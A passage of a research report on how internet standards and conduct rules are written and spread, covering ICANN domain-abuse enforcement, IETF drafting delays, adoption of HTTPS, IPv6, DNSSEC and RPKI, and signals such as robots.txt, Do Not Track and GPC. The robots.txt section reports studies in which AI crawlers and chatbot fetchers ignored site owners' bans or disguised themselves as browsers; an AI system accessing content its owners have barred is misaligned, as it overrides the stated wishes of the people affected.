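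These are associations, and some must reflect differences between the registrars themselves. For example, free security certificates were associated with 81 percent fewer malicious names, though a free certificate should help a phisher if it has any effect. Other evidence supports the finding on price. Phishing names cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for benign ones, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

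How quickly registrars removed malicious names made almost no difference to where criminals registered them. The researchers reported 768 phishing names to registrars, and these stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for names they did not report. An hour may be enough to collect passwords. The data predate the 2024 amendments but cast doubt on them, because the amendments mainly require registrars to react. The 15 days that registrars have to confirm a buyer's details also seems very long when phishing names last about an hour.

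Some registrars used their tolerance of abuse as a selling point. Trustname advertised itself as "bulletproof" and let customers who had seriously broken its rules move their domain names elsewhere. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that names registered there were used to impersonate banks and a tax agency, and that ICANN sent Trustname four breach notices in 78 days. ICANN ended its accreditation on 27 August 2026, almost 29 months after the duty to act on abuse took effect. It was the first termination on abuse grounds. ICANN terminates registrars more often for other breaches. It sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026 alone, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

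Interisle found that five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names created in 2025. A few more enforcement cases like Trustname's could therefore reach a large share of the abuse, although criminals can move. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier work which found that spammers switched from China's .cn to other endings after its registry raised prices and tightened requirements.

### How long ICANN takes

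| Matter | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute procedure | US government's call for a study, June 1998 | First case, December 1999 | 1½ years |
| New round of endings | Window opens, January 2012 | Next window opens, April 2026 | Over 14 years |
| Replacement for public WHOIS | GDPR applies, May 2018 | Registrars must comply, August 2025 | Over 7 years |
| Abuse amendments | Negotiations, early 2023 | In force, April 2024 | About 15 months |
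| Checks on linked names | Council's small team recommends a policy on malicious registrations, October 2022 | Unfinished in December 2026 | Over 4 years so far |

In its guidebook for the 2012 round, ICANN set a goal of opening the next round within a year of closing that one. Most of the time between the two rounds went to reviews, a policy process on the rules for later rounds, and then carrying out that process's recommendations.

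The abuse amendments went faster because ICANN negotiated them directly with the registries and registrars. Governments asked for changes during the public comment period, but ICANN put the original wording to a vote of the companies, and 80 percent of registries' votes and 94 percent of registrars' were in favour. A policy that goes through the whole ICANN community takes years, but it gives governments, trademark owners and civil society a place in the drafting. The quicker route gave people who suffer from abuse little more than a chance to comment, and it probably explains why the amendments cover reacting to abuse but not preventing it.

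Governments called the amendments a first step. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's committee of governments, describes what followed. In May 2023 a small team of the council that makes policy for generic names concluded that bulk registration was not yet a subject for binding policy, partly because nobody had defined it. In December 2025 the council launched a policy process to make registrars check a customer's other names once one proves abusive. It postponed a second process, on automated access for new customers, although Nosyk and colleagues found that this feature had the strongest link to abuse. The first group has published its proposals ahead of its February 2027 target. Under them, registrars would use their own customer records to do some of the searching that investigators once did in WHOIS.

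### The case for a narrow ICANN

ICANN's defenders say it is slow and limited on purpose. Its bylaws bar it from regulating content. Mark Datysgeld, commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, describes the root as a unique chokepoint, a single list that everyone needs. A body that controlled that list and also judged what people publish could silence anyone on the internet, and governments would compete to control it. ICANN has kept every name unique without taking on that role, which is an achievement. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula and Vinton Cerf credit ICANN's open and neutral management with part of the internet's global reach.

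Critics doubt ICANN's neutrality. Chris McElroy, whose article Datysgeld was commenting on, recalls that ICANN ignored advice from its working groups and that new domain endings went to companies able to pay about $180,000 to apply. After a security review in 2021, ICANN's board rejected 38 of the 63 recommendations. One of those rejected was to publish reports naming the registries and registrars whose domains contribute most to abuse, which would not have required ICANN to judge content.

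The argument about content is strong against widening the definition of abuse to cover scams and offensive material, but much weaker against checks at the point of sale. A registrar can confirm a phone number before a name goes live, or make a new customer wait before registering thousands of names, without looking at any website. Such checks do slow down honest buyers and make it harder to publish anonymously, and non-commercial users have raised concerns about the checks on linked names. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that in October 2026 governments again asked for owners' details to be confirmed before a name can go live, and for the checks on linked names to be in force before any ending from the new round goes online. Registrars said they were willing to keep talking about the 15 days.

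## Measurements of delay: how long rules take to write and to spread

The certificate and domain-name cases give too few dates to show how long a standards body normally takes. The IETF is easier to measure because it publishes hundreds of documents a year and keeps the dated drafts of each one in a public database. Several researchers have used those records to time the drafting, and others have counted how many websites and networks later did what the documents describe.

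### Writing a standard at the IETF

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft. A working group, a committee on one subject, debates the draft on a mailing list while its authors revise it. If the group reaches rough consensus, the whole IETF reviews the draft, which is then published as a numbered document called an RFC (Request for Comments). Some RFCs set standards, and others only offer information or describe experiments.

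*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) measured the time from first draft to publication for 5,707 RFCs. The median rose from 469 days for those published in 2001 to 1,170 days for those published in 2020. Perkins, one of the team, gives the second figure for 2022 in a later talk, *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (2024), but the data stop at the end of 2020, so 2020 is correct.

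Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, drew 20 RFCs at random from each of three years and examined the history of each. The median delay was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018. The 2018 documents that went through working groups took three years and four months on average. Working group discussion took about 80 percent of the time, and the final reviews and the editing took roughly a tenth each.

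Twenty documents is a small sample, as Huitema stresses, but his figures agree well with McQuistin's. Together they suggest that most of the slowdown came in the ten years after 1998, and that the pace has changed little since. The network researcher Geoff Huston gave a much longer estimate of six to eight years in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (2024), but did not explain the calculation. Only one of the twenty documents in Huitema's 2018 sample took more than six years, so the figure of a little over three years is more believable.

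The time seems to go on rewriting, because McQuistin and colleagues found that the delay was strongly correlated with the number of drafts. Newer RFCs also refer to more earlier documents and contain more formal requirements per page, but neither trend was strongly correlated with the delay. Longer documents are not the cause, since the median page count stayed about the same. Length is a poor guide to individual cases too. In Huitema's sample, an eight-page standard took 1,228 days and a 158-page one took 771.

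Some of the delay may come from a shortage of reviewers. Huitema divided average attendance at IETF meetings by the number of RFCs published in the same year and got 8.0 people per document in 1998, 3.8 in 2008 and 5.1 in 2018. He calls this only a vague indication of the attention each document gets, because it treats all participants and documents as equivalent.

### What money did to the drafting

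In the 1990s the IETF changed from a gathering of researchers into a place where companies had products at stake. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked whether this change slowed its work. He models a committee in which each member has its own design. In every round, members incur a cost to take part and may improve their designs. The member with the best design proposes it as the standard and may offer concessions to the others, who must all agree. Everyone gains from a better standard, but the winner gains extra, for example by not having to redesign its product.

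In an invented example, a committee has two members. Adopting today's best design is worth 10 to each of them, plus 6 to the one that owns it. Each expects another round to be worth 12, because either might win it. Agreeing now is better for the pair, with a total of 26 against 24, but the other member will hold out unless it gets at least 2 more. The owner can give up as much as 4 before another round becomes the better choice. If the other member receives the full value of what the owner gives up, a concession of 2 is enough. If it receives only 40 percent, which is plausible when the concession is an awkward technical compromise and not cash, the owner would have to give up 5. The owner refuses, and the committee goes another round, which leaves the pair worse off.

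The model predicts that some delay is useful, since designs improve, but that delay becomes excessive when winning is worth a lot and concessions work badly. This is hard to test because commercially important standards may also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore compared standards with informational and experimental RFCs. These go through the same process, often in the same working group, but don't carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

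His data cover 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of a group's mailing list that wrote from company addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with other documents. The company share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. His other estimates ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point, or about five months to a year for the same rise.

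That is good evidence that commercial conflict slows a body known for minimal standards, but conflict accounts for only part of the slowdown. With each successive year of submission, standards took 49 days longer, and the informational and experimental documents took 31 days longer. Nearly two-thirds of the yearly increase therefore also appears in documents that Simcoe assumes were uncontested. Some controversial standards probably ended up in that category, which would make his estimate of the effect of conflict too low.

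Simcoe found the strongest effect among standards for applications and for transport (the layer of TCP) and a much weaker one among those for routing, which fits the hourglass picture. IP was already settled when the companies arrived, so nobody could gain much by reopening it. The thin waist seems to have kept conflict out of the shared layer, but a new standard above it still took as long as the companies involved needed to agree.

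### How long four standards took to spread

No one is required to use an RFC once it is published. Bucknall and colleagues trace four additions to the internet's original protocols and find that each was still spreading slowly long after the engineering was finished.

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The IETF published it in 2000, but for years it was common only for payments, where the card industry required it. Certificates cost money and were hard to install, and sites lost very little by going without them. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default. *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced* (2026) cites a measurement that 92.1 percent of web visits now use HTTPS. Visits are concentrated on big sites, so the share of all sites that use it is probably lower.

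IPv6 has taken longer to spread. By 1990 engineers saw that the internet would run short of addresses, and they expected one class of them to run out in 1994 (Huston, 2025, *How We Measure*). Stopgaps postponed the shortage, and the IETF published a first version of IPv6, the replacement protocol, in the mid-1990s and a settled version in 1998. The share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). The share is 73 percent in France and 4 percent in Egypt.

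Whether most users have IPv6 depends on how they are counted. Google counts its own visitors and puts the share at 50 percent. APNIC, the regional address registry for Asia and the Pacific, weights each country by its number of internet users and gives 42 percent worldwide in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). A reader commenting on that article noted that both figures have risen by about 10 points every three years since 2018. At that rate, Google's would reach 90 percent around 2038 and APNIC's around 2040.

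A computer that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Early adopters must run both or pay for translation between them, and they gain little until others follow. Operators that had already invested in IPv4 equipment stretched their supply of addresses by making many customers share one. APNIC defends this as rational, and points out that newcomers such as Reliance Jio's mobile network in India built on IPv6 from the start because it was cheaper for them.

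DNSSEC, the system of signed domain lookups, has done worst. In 2025 only 7 percent of domains had a signature to check. Reports often give its adoption as more than a third, but CircleID explains that this figure is the share of users' lookups that go through a system that checks signatures. That share was about 36 percent in 2025, usually because the user's internet provider had arranged it. A lack of suppliers is not the cause, since all of ICANN's accredited registrars and 93.7 percent of domain endings support DNSSEC, according to *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced*.

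The trouble with DNSSEC is mostly upkeep. The owner of a signed domain name must give the registry a fingerprint of the signing key and replace it when the key changes, and a mistake makes the site unreachable for everyone who checks signatures. Software can do this automatically, and several country endings allow it. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) explains that the generic endings need ICANN's approval first. One of them, .com, has 159.4 million names, 42 percent of the world's total. In this case, a minimal technical standard is waiting for approval from a slower organization.

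The last of the four protects routing. Networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the original system accepted every announcement without checking it. A network that announces somebody else's block, by mistake or on purpose, can pull the block's traffic to itself. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI, the holder of a block signs a record naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the record. Deployment began in 2009, according to *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025), and the IETF published the design in 2012.

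Signed records covered 39.3 percent of IPv4 routes in February 2023. They passed half on 1 May 2024, as *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that day. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) puts coverage at 67.16 percent of all routes on 26 July 2026. The share had fallen slightly over the previous month because the total grew by 29,000 routes while only 15,000 more gained a record.

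Rejecting bad announcements has spread much less than signing. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that only 26.6 percent of the registry's measurement points had that protection. Signing carries little risk and protects the signer's own addresses. A network that rejects announcements may cut its customers off from a legitimate site whose owner made a mistake in the record, and about 8 percent of records in early 2023 had errors. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* mentions one such mistake that took all of North Korea offline.

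The danger is smaller than the low figure suggests. Kentik, which monitors network traffic, finds that announcements contradicting a record rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them, which also protects the smaller networks that connect through them. The effect of this type of conduct standard therefore depends more on which networks comply than on how many do.

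### Equipment that blocks change

Cost and weak incentives explain much of this delay, but a new protocol can also fail when the operators at both ends want to use it. Between two computers there are usually firewalls, address-sharing devices and monitoring boxes, which engineers call middleboxes. Many of them read the headers of passing packets and drop anything unfamiliar. Even if the specification allows new versions and options, middleboxes whose makers have only ever seen one version may treat a second as an attack, and the protocol ossifies.

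Even a low rate of faults is enough to stop a new version from spreading. If a connection crosses five boxes and each has a 1 percent chance of mishandling the new version, the connection fails 1 − 0.99⁵ of the time, or 4.9 percent. Users blame the browser, because everything worked before it changed, and its maker switches the feature off.

That happened to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. Early in 2017 Google turned it on in Chrome and had to turn it off because it cut off people behind one manufacturer's security equipment. The designers then disguised the opening messages of a version 1.3 connection as version 1.2 resuming an earlier session, and put the true version number in an optional field that older equipment ignores. According to Huitema, deployment tests created extra work when the text was almost ready, and the standard took 1,576 days. Ossification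 therefore delayed the writing of the standard as well as its adoption.

QUIC avoids the problem by hiding what middleboxes would otherwise come to depend on. Google began using this replacement for TCP in 2013, and the IETF published its own version in May 2021. QUIC travels inside UDP, an old, simple protocol that most equipment already lets through. It encrypts nearly all of its header, including the packet numbers and acknowledgements that TCP sends in the clear. Little stays readable beyond a connection identifier and, in the opening packets, a version number. A separate RFC lists the few features that will stay the same in every version, so equipment makers know what they can rely on.

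In 2016, Google's engineers changed one bit in a byte of flags that QUIC still left readable, and users behind one company's firewalls started losing packets. The firewall's makers had assumed that the byte would never change.

Network operators used to read TCP's headers to find out where packets were being lost, and they complained during the drafting of QUIC that its encryption would prevent this. Some networks also block UDP, which QUIC runs on, so browsers still need TCP as a fallback. Encrypting headers works only for protocols that run at the two ends of a connection. Routers have to read the address on every packet, so it could not have helped IPv6.

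### What shortened the wait

Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and a government order with finally making HTTPS normal. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, opened to the public in December 2015 with software that obtained and renewed them automatically. In Firefox's usage data, about 39 percent of page loads were encrypted then, 58 percent in June 2017 and 81 percent in February 2020.

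In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. In October 2017 Google reported that 64 percent of Chrome's traffic on Android phones was encrypted, up from 42 percent a year before, and that 71 of the 100 most popular sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37. The American government had ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

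All three changes fall within about three years, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed. The order applied only to the government's own sites and can hardly have moved the total much by itself. Free certificates and warnings probably depended on each other, because site owners needed both a reason to get a certificate and one they could afford.

Email allows a clearer comparison of adoption before and after a requirement. The original mail protocol lets anyone send mail under any address. The IETF published three remedies between 2006 and 2015. SPF lists the machines that may send a domain's mail, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC ties both to the address the reader sees and specifies what the receiver should do with messages that fail. Few senders saw a need to use all three. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 they would require all three from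 bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Senders who ignored the rule risked having their mail rejected.

Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 percent. Google made the rule and supplied the count, but the drop is large and came within a year, after the full set of standards had been available for nearly a decade. The effect on fraud is less certain, because a sender can comply with a DMARC record set to take no action against forgeries, and a criminal can authenticate his own domain.

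Kentik found that signed routing-security records covered 4 percent of China's routes in April 2026 and 81 percent by July. China's national registry had published the records on behalf of the big state carriers, and the largest record went from 69 authorisations to 19,975. The increase raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55 to 77 percent. A few people at one registry could make the decision for most of a country, which isn't true of source-address filtering or IPv6.

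Financial incentives can also help a standard spread. APNIC Labs reported in 2023 that about 60 percent of Dutch .nl names used DNSSEC, compared with 4.3 percent of .com names. The Dutch registry had offered financial incentives for using it. Both domains used the same technical standard, so the gap must come from price, administration and the number of registrars each registry had to persuade.

### The times side by side

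The table measures adoption time from publication until most of those concerned had complied. For the certificate and domain rules, it uses the dates in the two case histories.

| Rule | Time to write | Time until most complied | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | About 5 years, to 2000 | About 17 years | 92% of web visits |
| IPv6 | About 8 years, to 1998 | 28 years on Google's count; not yet on APNIC's | 42–50% of users |
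| DNSSEC signing | About 8 years from a first version, to 2005 | Not yet, after 21 years | 7% of domains |
| RPKI, signing routes | About 3 years from the first trials, to 2012 | 12 years | 67% of routes |
| RPKI, rejecting bad routes | The same | Not yet, after 14 years | 27% of measuring points |
| Public logs of certificates | Published 2013 | Nearly 5 years, when Chrome required them | Required by all major browsers |
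| 398-day limit on certificates | 3 years from the first ballot; Apple imposed it | At once, for new certificates | Replaced by 200 days |
| 200-day limit on certificates | 108 days | 10 months, on a fixed date | In force since March 2026 |
| Trademark disputes over domains | 14 months from the US request | 4 months to the first case | Text unchanged since 1999 |
| Replacement for public WHOIS | 5¾ years from the GDPR's start | 18 months | In force since August 2025 |
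| Registrars' duty to act on abuse | About 15 months | On the day it took effect | First termination August 2026 |

Rules backed by a gatekeeper or a contract took from a few months to six years to write, and then reached nearly everyone on a set date. The voluntary rules took more than a decade to spread that widely, and two of the five still haven't. But the date a rule takes legal effect can overstate compliance, since a registrar can be bound by the duty to act on abuse and still neglect it. Outsiders can, by contrast, observe the adoption of HTTPS or IPv6.

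The drafting times exclude drafts that never became RFCs. Huston counted 39,719 drafts since 1989, of which about one in five became RFCs. Nobody knows how many of the rest were bad ideas and how many were good ones that a rival company defeated by prolonging the debate. The times are also measured from the first draft, but the need for a rule may be much older. European regulators were raising concerns about WHOIS fifteen years before the GDPR applied.

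Slow adoption of a standard is not always a failure. Critics of DNSSEC argue that most sites do not need it, because a visitor whose lookup has been tampered with will usually get a certificate warning anyway. If they are right, many owners who never signed their domains made a sensible decision, but adoption counts do not distinguish them from owners who neglected to sign.

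## Natural experiments with conduct signals: robots.txt, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Browser makers and large mail providers got companies to follow their conduct rules by refusing those that did not. Other conduct standards on the web are only signals, short machine-readable messages in which one party states how it would like another to behave. The receiver can usually ignore the message without consequence, so by the externality argument, compliance should stall unless a law or a gatekeeper steps in. Four signals introduced since 1994 can be used to check that prediction.

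### A file that asks crawlers to stay away

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them, usually for a search engine. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that site owners list the pages they wanted crawlers to avoid in a text file called robots.txt. With two lines, `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`, an owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler to avoid the whole site. The convention spread informally, and the IETF did not publish it as an RFC until 2022. The RFC warns that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" (quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026).

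Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found a robots.txt file on 582,281 of the 610,681 working sites they reached among the million most popular. This near-universal adoption does not count against the externality argument, because publishing the file takes a site owner almost no effort or money, and it is the crawler's operator who gives up pages by complying.

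Search engines had a reason to make that sacrifice, because sites gave them access in return for visitors. AI has weakened this exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Pew Research Center records of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15 percent when none did, though Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

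Many site owners have not reacted to AI crawlers. Cui and colleagues found that 7.4 percent of the robots.txt files named at least one AI crawler. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt.

### How AI crawlers respond

Liu and colleagues also tested compliance directly. They built two websites, one that barred all crawlers and one that barred AI crawlers by name, and logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven complied. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched robots.txt but crawled the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to ChatGPT users' questions, visited once without fetching robots.txt.

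The researchers then asked chatbots to open the sites. OpenAI's and Meta's own assistants obeyed robots.txt. Outside developers ran another 23 crawlers for add-on apps in ChatGPT's store. Of these, 20 never fetched robots.txt, and only one fetched and obeyed it. The samples are small, but they suggest that companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to comply than obscure ones.

Cui and colleagues got a different result for ChatGPT-User. It fetched pages from their test server that robots.txt disallowed, although OpenAI had stated in its documentation that the crawler would comply. The results may differ only because the tests were run at different times.

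Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested whether a ban keeps a site's content out of chatbots' answers. They set up 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented facts, such as a person's home town, so that a fact in a chatbot's answer revealed which crawler had supplied it. After two months they barred all crawlers from ten of the sites and took the other ten offline. Of 18 chatbots, 12 kept repeating content from both groups.

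This does not prove that any of the 12 broke the rule, because they probably drew on copies made before the ban, which robots.txt cannot remove. But the experiment also showed that naming AI crawlers in robots.txt gives a site owner little control. Ten chatbots repeated content collected by search engines' crawlers, often those of another company. Six fetched pages with software that looked like an ordinary browser.

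The largest counts come from TollBit, which monitors bots and sells content licensing, so it benefits from alarming numbers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, a fourfold rise. Digiday reported 30 percent for the last quarter of 2025, though another press account gave 13 percent for the same period. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15 percent of AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. These figures do not establish a trend, because the last one counts fetchers rather than requests.

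Bot operators seldom admit to violating robots.txt and more often argue that it does not apply. In December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply, and it now says that robots.txt may not apply when a user's question prompted the visit. Perplexity and Google take the same view of their own user-prompted fetchers, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file, including the one that fetches pages for users. The argument has some force, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to consult robots.txt, and the RFC leaves unclear what counts as a robot. But a site owner who bars ChatGPT-User by name has plainly objected to its visits.

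Operators have little legal reason to resolve the doubt in the owner's favour. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) explains that compliance is voluntary and that ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal.

### The IETF's AI-preferences group

A site owner can use robots.txt to ask a crawler to stay out, but not to limit what it does with the pages it may collect. Google and Apple work around this with the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, which no actual crawler uses. By blocking one of these names, an owner asks the company not to train AI on pages that its search crawler gathers, but each company decides what its own name covers. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to agree on common terms.

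A two-day meeting that July left two issues unsettled, according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025). One of the draft's editors works for Open Future. The formal last call for objections closed on 18 September 2025 (Nottingham, *WG Last Call*, 2025) without producing consensus. By March 2026 the group had cut many of the disputed terms. The IETF (2026) minutes record Mark Nottingham, one of the group's chairs, as saying that it made progress at its interim meetings but little between them.

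The 19 August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories left, AI training and search. An owner who writes `train-ai=n, search=y` objects to training and permits search. The search category excludes AI-written summaries. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. According to notes in the draft, its core sections still lack consensus, although the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page had given August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard.

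The group has therefore spent well over a year on a vocabulary of two terms, with large sums at stake for publishers and AI companies. Simcoe's work on commercial conflict would predict such a delay. The cuts may make agreement easier, but they removed a proposed term for the use of pages in AI-generated answers, the subject of many current disputes.

Even with agreement, the specification would not ensure that anyone follows a preference, as Keller and Thomson state. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, adds that the group does not try to authenticate crawlers. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically.

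### P3P and false declarations

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. P3P reversed the direction of the signal by having websites describe their own privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. A short version, the compact policy, was a string of codes covering details such as what data the site collected and who received it.

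Unlike robots.txt, P3P had a partial gatekeeper in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6. The browser blocked many third-party cookies (small files that let one company follow a visitor across several sites) unless they came with an acceptable compact policy. But it could check only the codes in that policy, not what a company did with the data.

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third, including those of 21 of the 100 most visited sites. Some errors were typos, but thousands of sites used identical invalid codes that online advice had recommended for getting cookies past Internet Explorer. Nearly all the invalid policies got cookies through, because the browser ignored codes it did not recognise. Google sent a sentence in English saying that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet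 Explorer still accepted the cookies.

W3C formally retired P3P in 2018. The check had made things worse in one respect, because sites lost their cookies if they left out the codes but kept them if they sent meaningless ones.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was far simpler. A browser with the setting switched on added one line, `DNT: 1`, to each page request. Firefox introduced it in 2011, and the other main browsers soon followed. A W3C group then tried to define "track". Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people who sent the signal, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as measuring their campaigns.

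Microsoft made matters worse in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default did not express a user's choice and that companies need not honour it. Their main trade alliance left the W3C group in 2013, and the group closed in January 2019 with few companies honouring the signal. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it did not respond.

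Global Privacy Control, or GPC, began in 2020 as a project of browser makers, publishers and researchers. It also adds one line, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to each web request. By then California's Consumer Privacy Act had given residents the right to stop businesses selling their personal information, and the state's regulations made a browser signal a valid way to use that right. The signal therefore had a legal meaning, and businesses could be penalized for ignoring it.

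California has penalised companies for failing to honour opt-out signals. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the attorney general, including that it had ignored GPC. The health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025 after it kept sharing data with advertisers about users who had opted out, including through GPC. That September the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for not honouring such signals. Another state law, AB 566, requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

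Compliance is still patchy. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) reports website crawls showing that in 2025 a site's own consent tool was a more effective way for Californians to opt out than GPC, though advertising cookies still appeared after they used the tool. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an audit of an earlier opt-out system in which 90 percent of advertising and analytics domains never read the signal that websites were meant to pass on. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites a more favourable result, in which one class of persistent cookies fell by an average of 30 percent when a browser sent GPC.

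*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found that only 64 US bank websites respected GPC, while 1,454 banks, 70 percent of the sample, allowed third-party cookies. Many of those banks may have had no duty to respond to GPC, because the California act exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

### How much of the difference is law

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are technically almost identical, so comparing them comes closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of law. A Berlin court provided a smaller test in 2023, when it ruled that LinkedIn could not tell users that it ignored Do Not Track. Advertisers had dismissed the signal a decade earlier, but the court held that it could be a valid objection under the GDPR.

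GPC is also a narrower request than Do Not Track. A site that honours it can still use its own visitors' data for its own purposes, so honouring it costs less. By 2020 many companies had installed consent software to satisfy European law, and adapting it to GPC was cheaper than building a response to Do Not Track would have been in 2012. No one measured compliance with both signals by the same method. The law is the best explanation for why large companies honour GPC at all, since doing so costs them advertising revenue, but the evidence is not good enough to estimate the size of the law's effect.

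Whether a fine deters a company depends on both its size and its likelihood. Suppose a retailer earns $200,000 a year by selling the data of visitors who have opted out, and a fine would cost it $1.3 million. Ignoring the signal is profitable unless the chance of a fine in any year is above about 15 percent (200,000 ÷ 1,300,000). With a handful of published cases in several years, many companies could reasonably put their own risk well below that.

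### From signal to consequence

For a signal to change conduct, the parties must agree on what it means, someone must be able to detect breaches, and breaches must have consequences for the offender. Bulk email now meets all three conditions, because a mail provider can check each message and reject those that fail.

| Signal | Agreed meaning | Detecting a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
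| P3P | Yes, in detailed codes | Hard, because the data use is hidden | Blocked cookies for missing codes, little for false ones |
| Do Not Track | No | Possible in part, but no agreed test | Almost none |
| GPC | Yes, set by California law | Officials can send the signal and watch the traffic | Fines in a few cases |
| robots.txt, for AI | Disputed for fetches that a user prompts | Only if the crawler can be identified | Bad publicity, sometimes blocking |

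A law modelled on California's would probably do less for robots.txt than it has for GPC, because violators are harder to identify. A regulator testing GPC knows which company runs the website, but a site owner sees only a visitor's network address and stated name, which may be false. Crawlers would first need a reliable form of identification, or the owner would need help from someone who can recognise them.

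Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, is taking on that role. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block crawlers that gather training data or fetch pages for AI agents, on pages with advertisements at newly added sites. Site owners may hesitate to block crawlers. PPC Land cites research by Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of barring AI crawlers through robots.txt.

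## The record of detailed regimes: security certification, bank capital and aircraft design

The rules for security certification, bank capital and aircraft design run to hundreds of pages and have the backing of regulators or government buyers, unlike robots.txt and Do Not Track. When these regimes fell behind, it was usually because a text or a certificate no longer matched the technology, rather than because of disobedience.

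### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s the US military wanted to keep classified files on computers that people without security clearance also used, and its advisers reported that no existing system was safe enough. In August 1983 the Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into classes from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to control who could open each file and record what users did. From B1 upward the system also had to enforce classification labels, so that a program handling secret data could not copy it into a file that an uncleared user could read.

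A new centre at the National Security Agency evaluated commercial products, and its staff expected makers to pass at C2 and then move up to higher ratings. Lipner, who reviewed the original text of the Orange Book and later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme, describes a different outcome in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them repeats of the same product, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want classification labels, and the Naval Research Laboratory found an email system based on them almost unusable.

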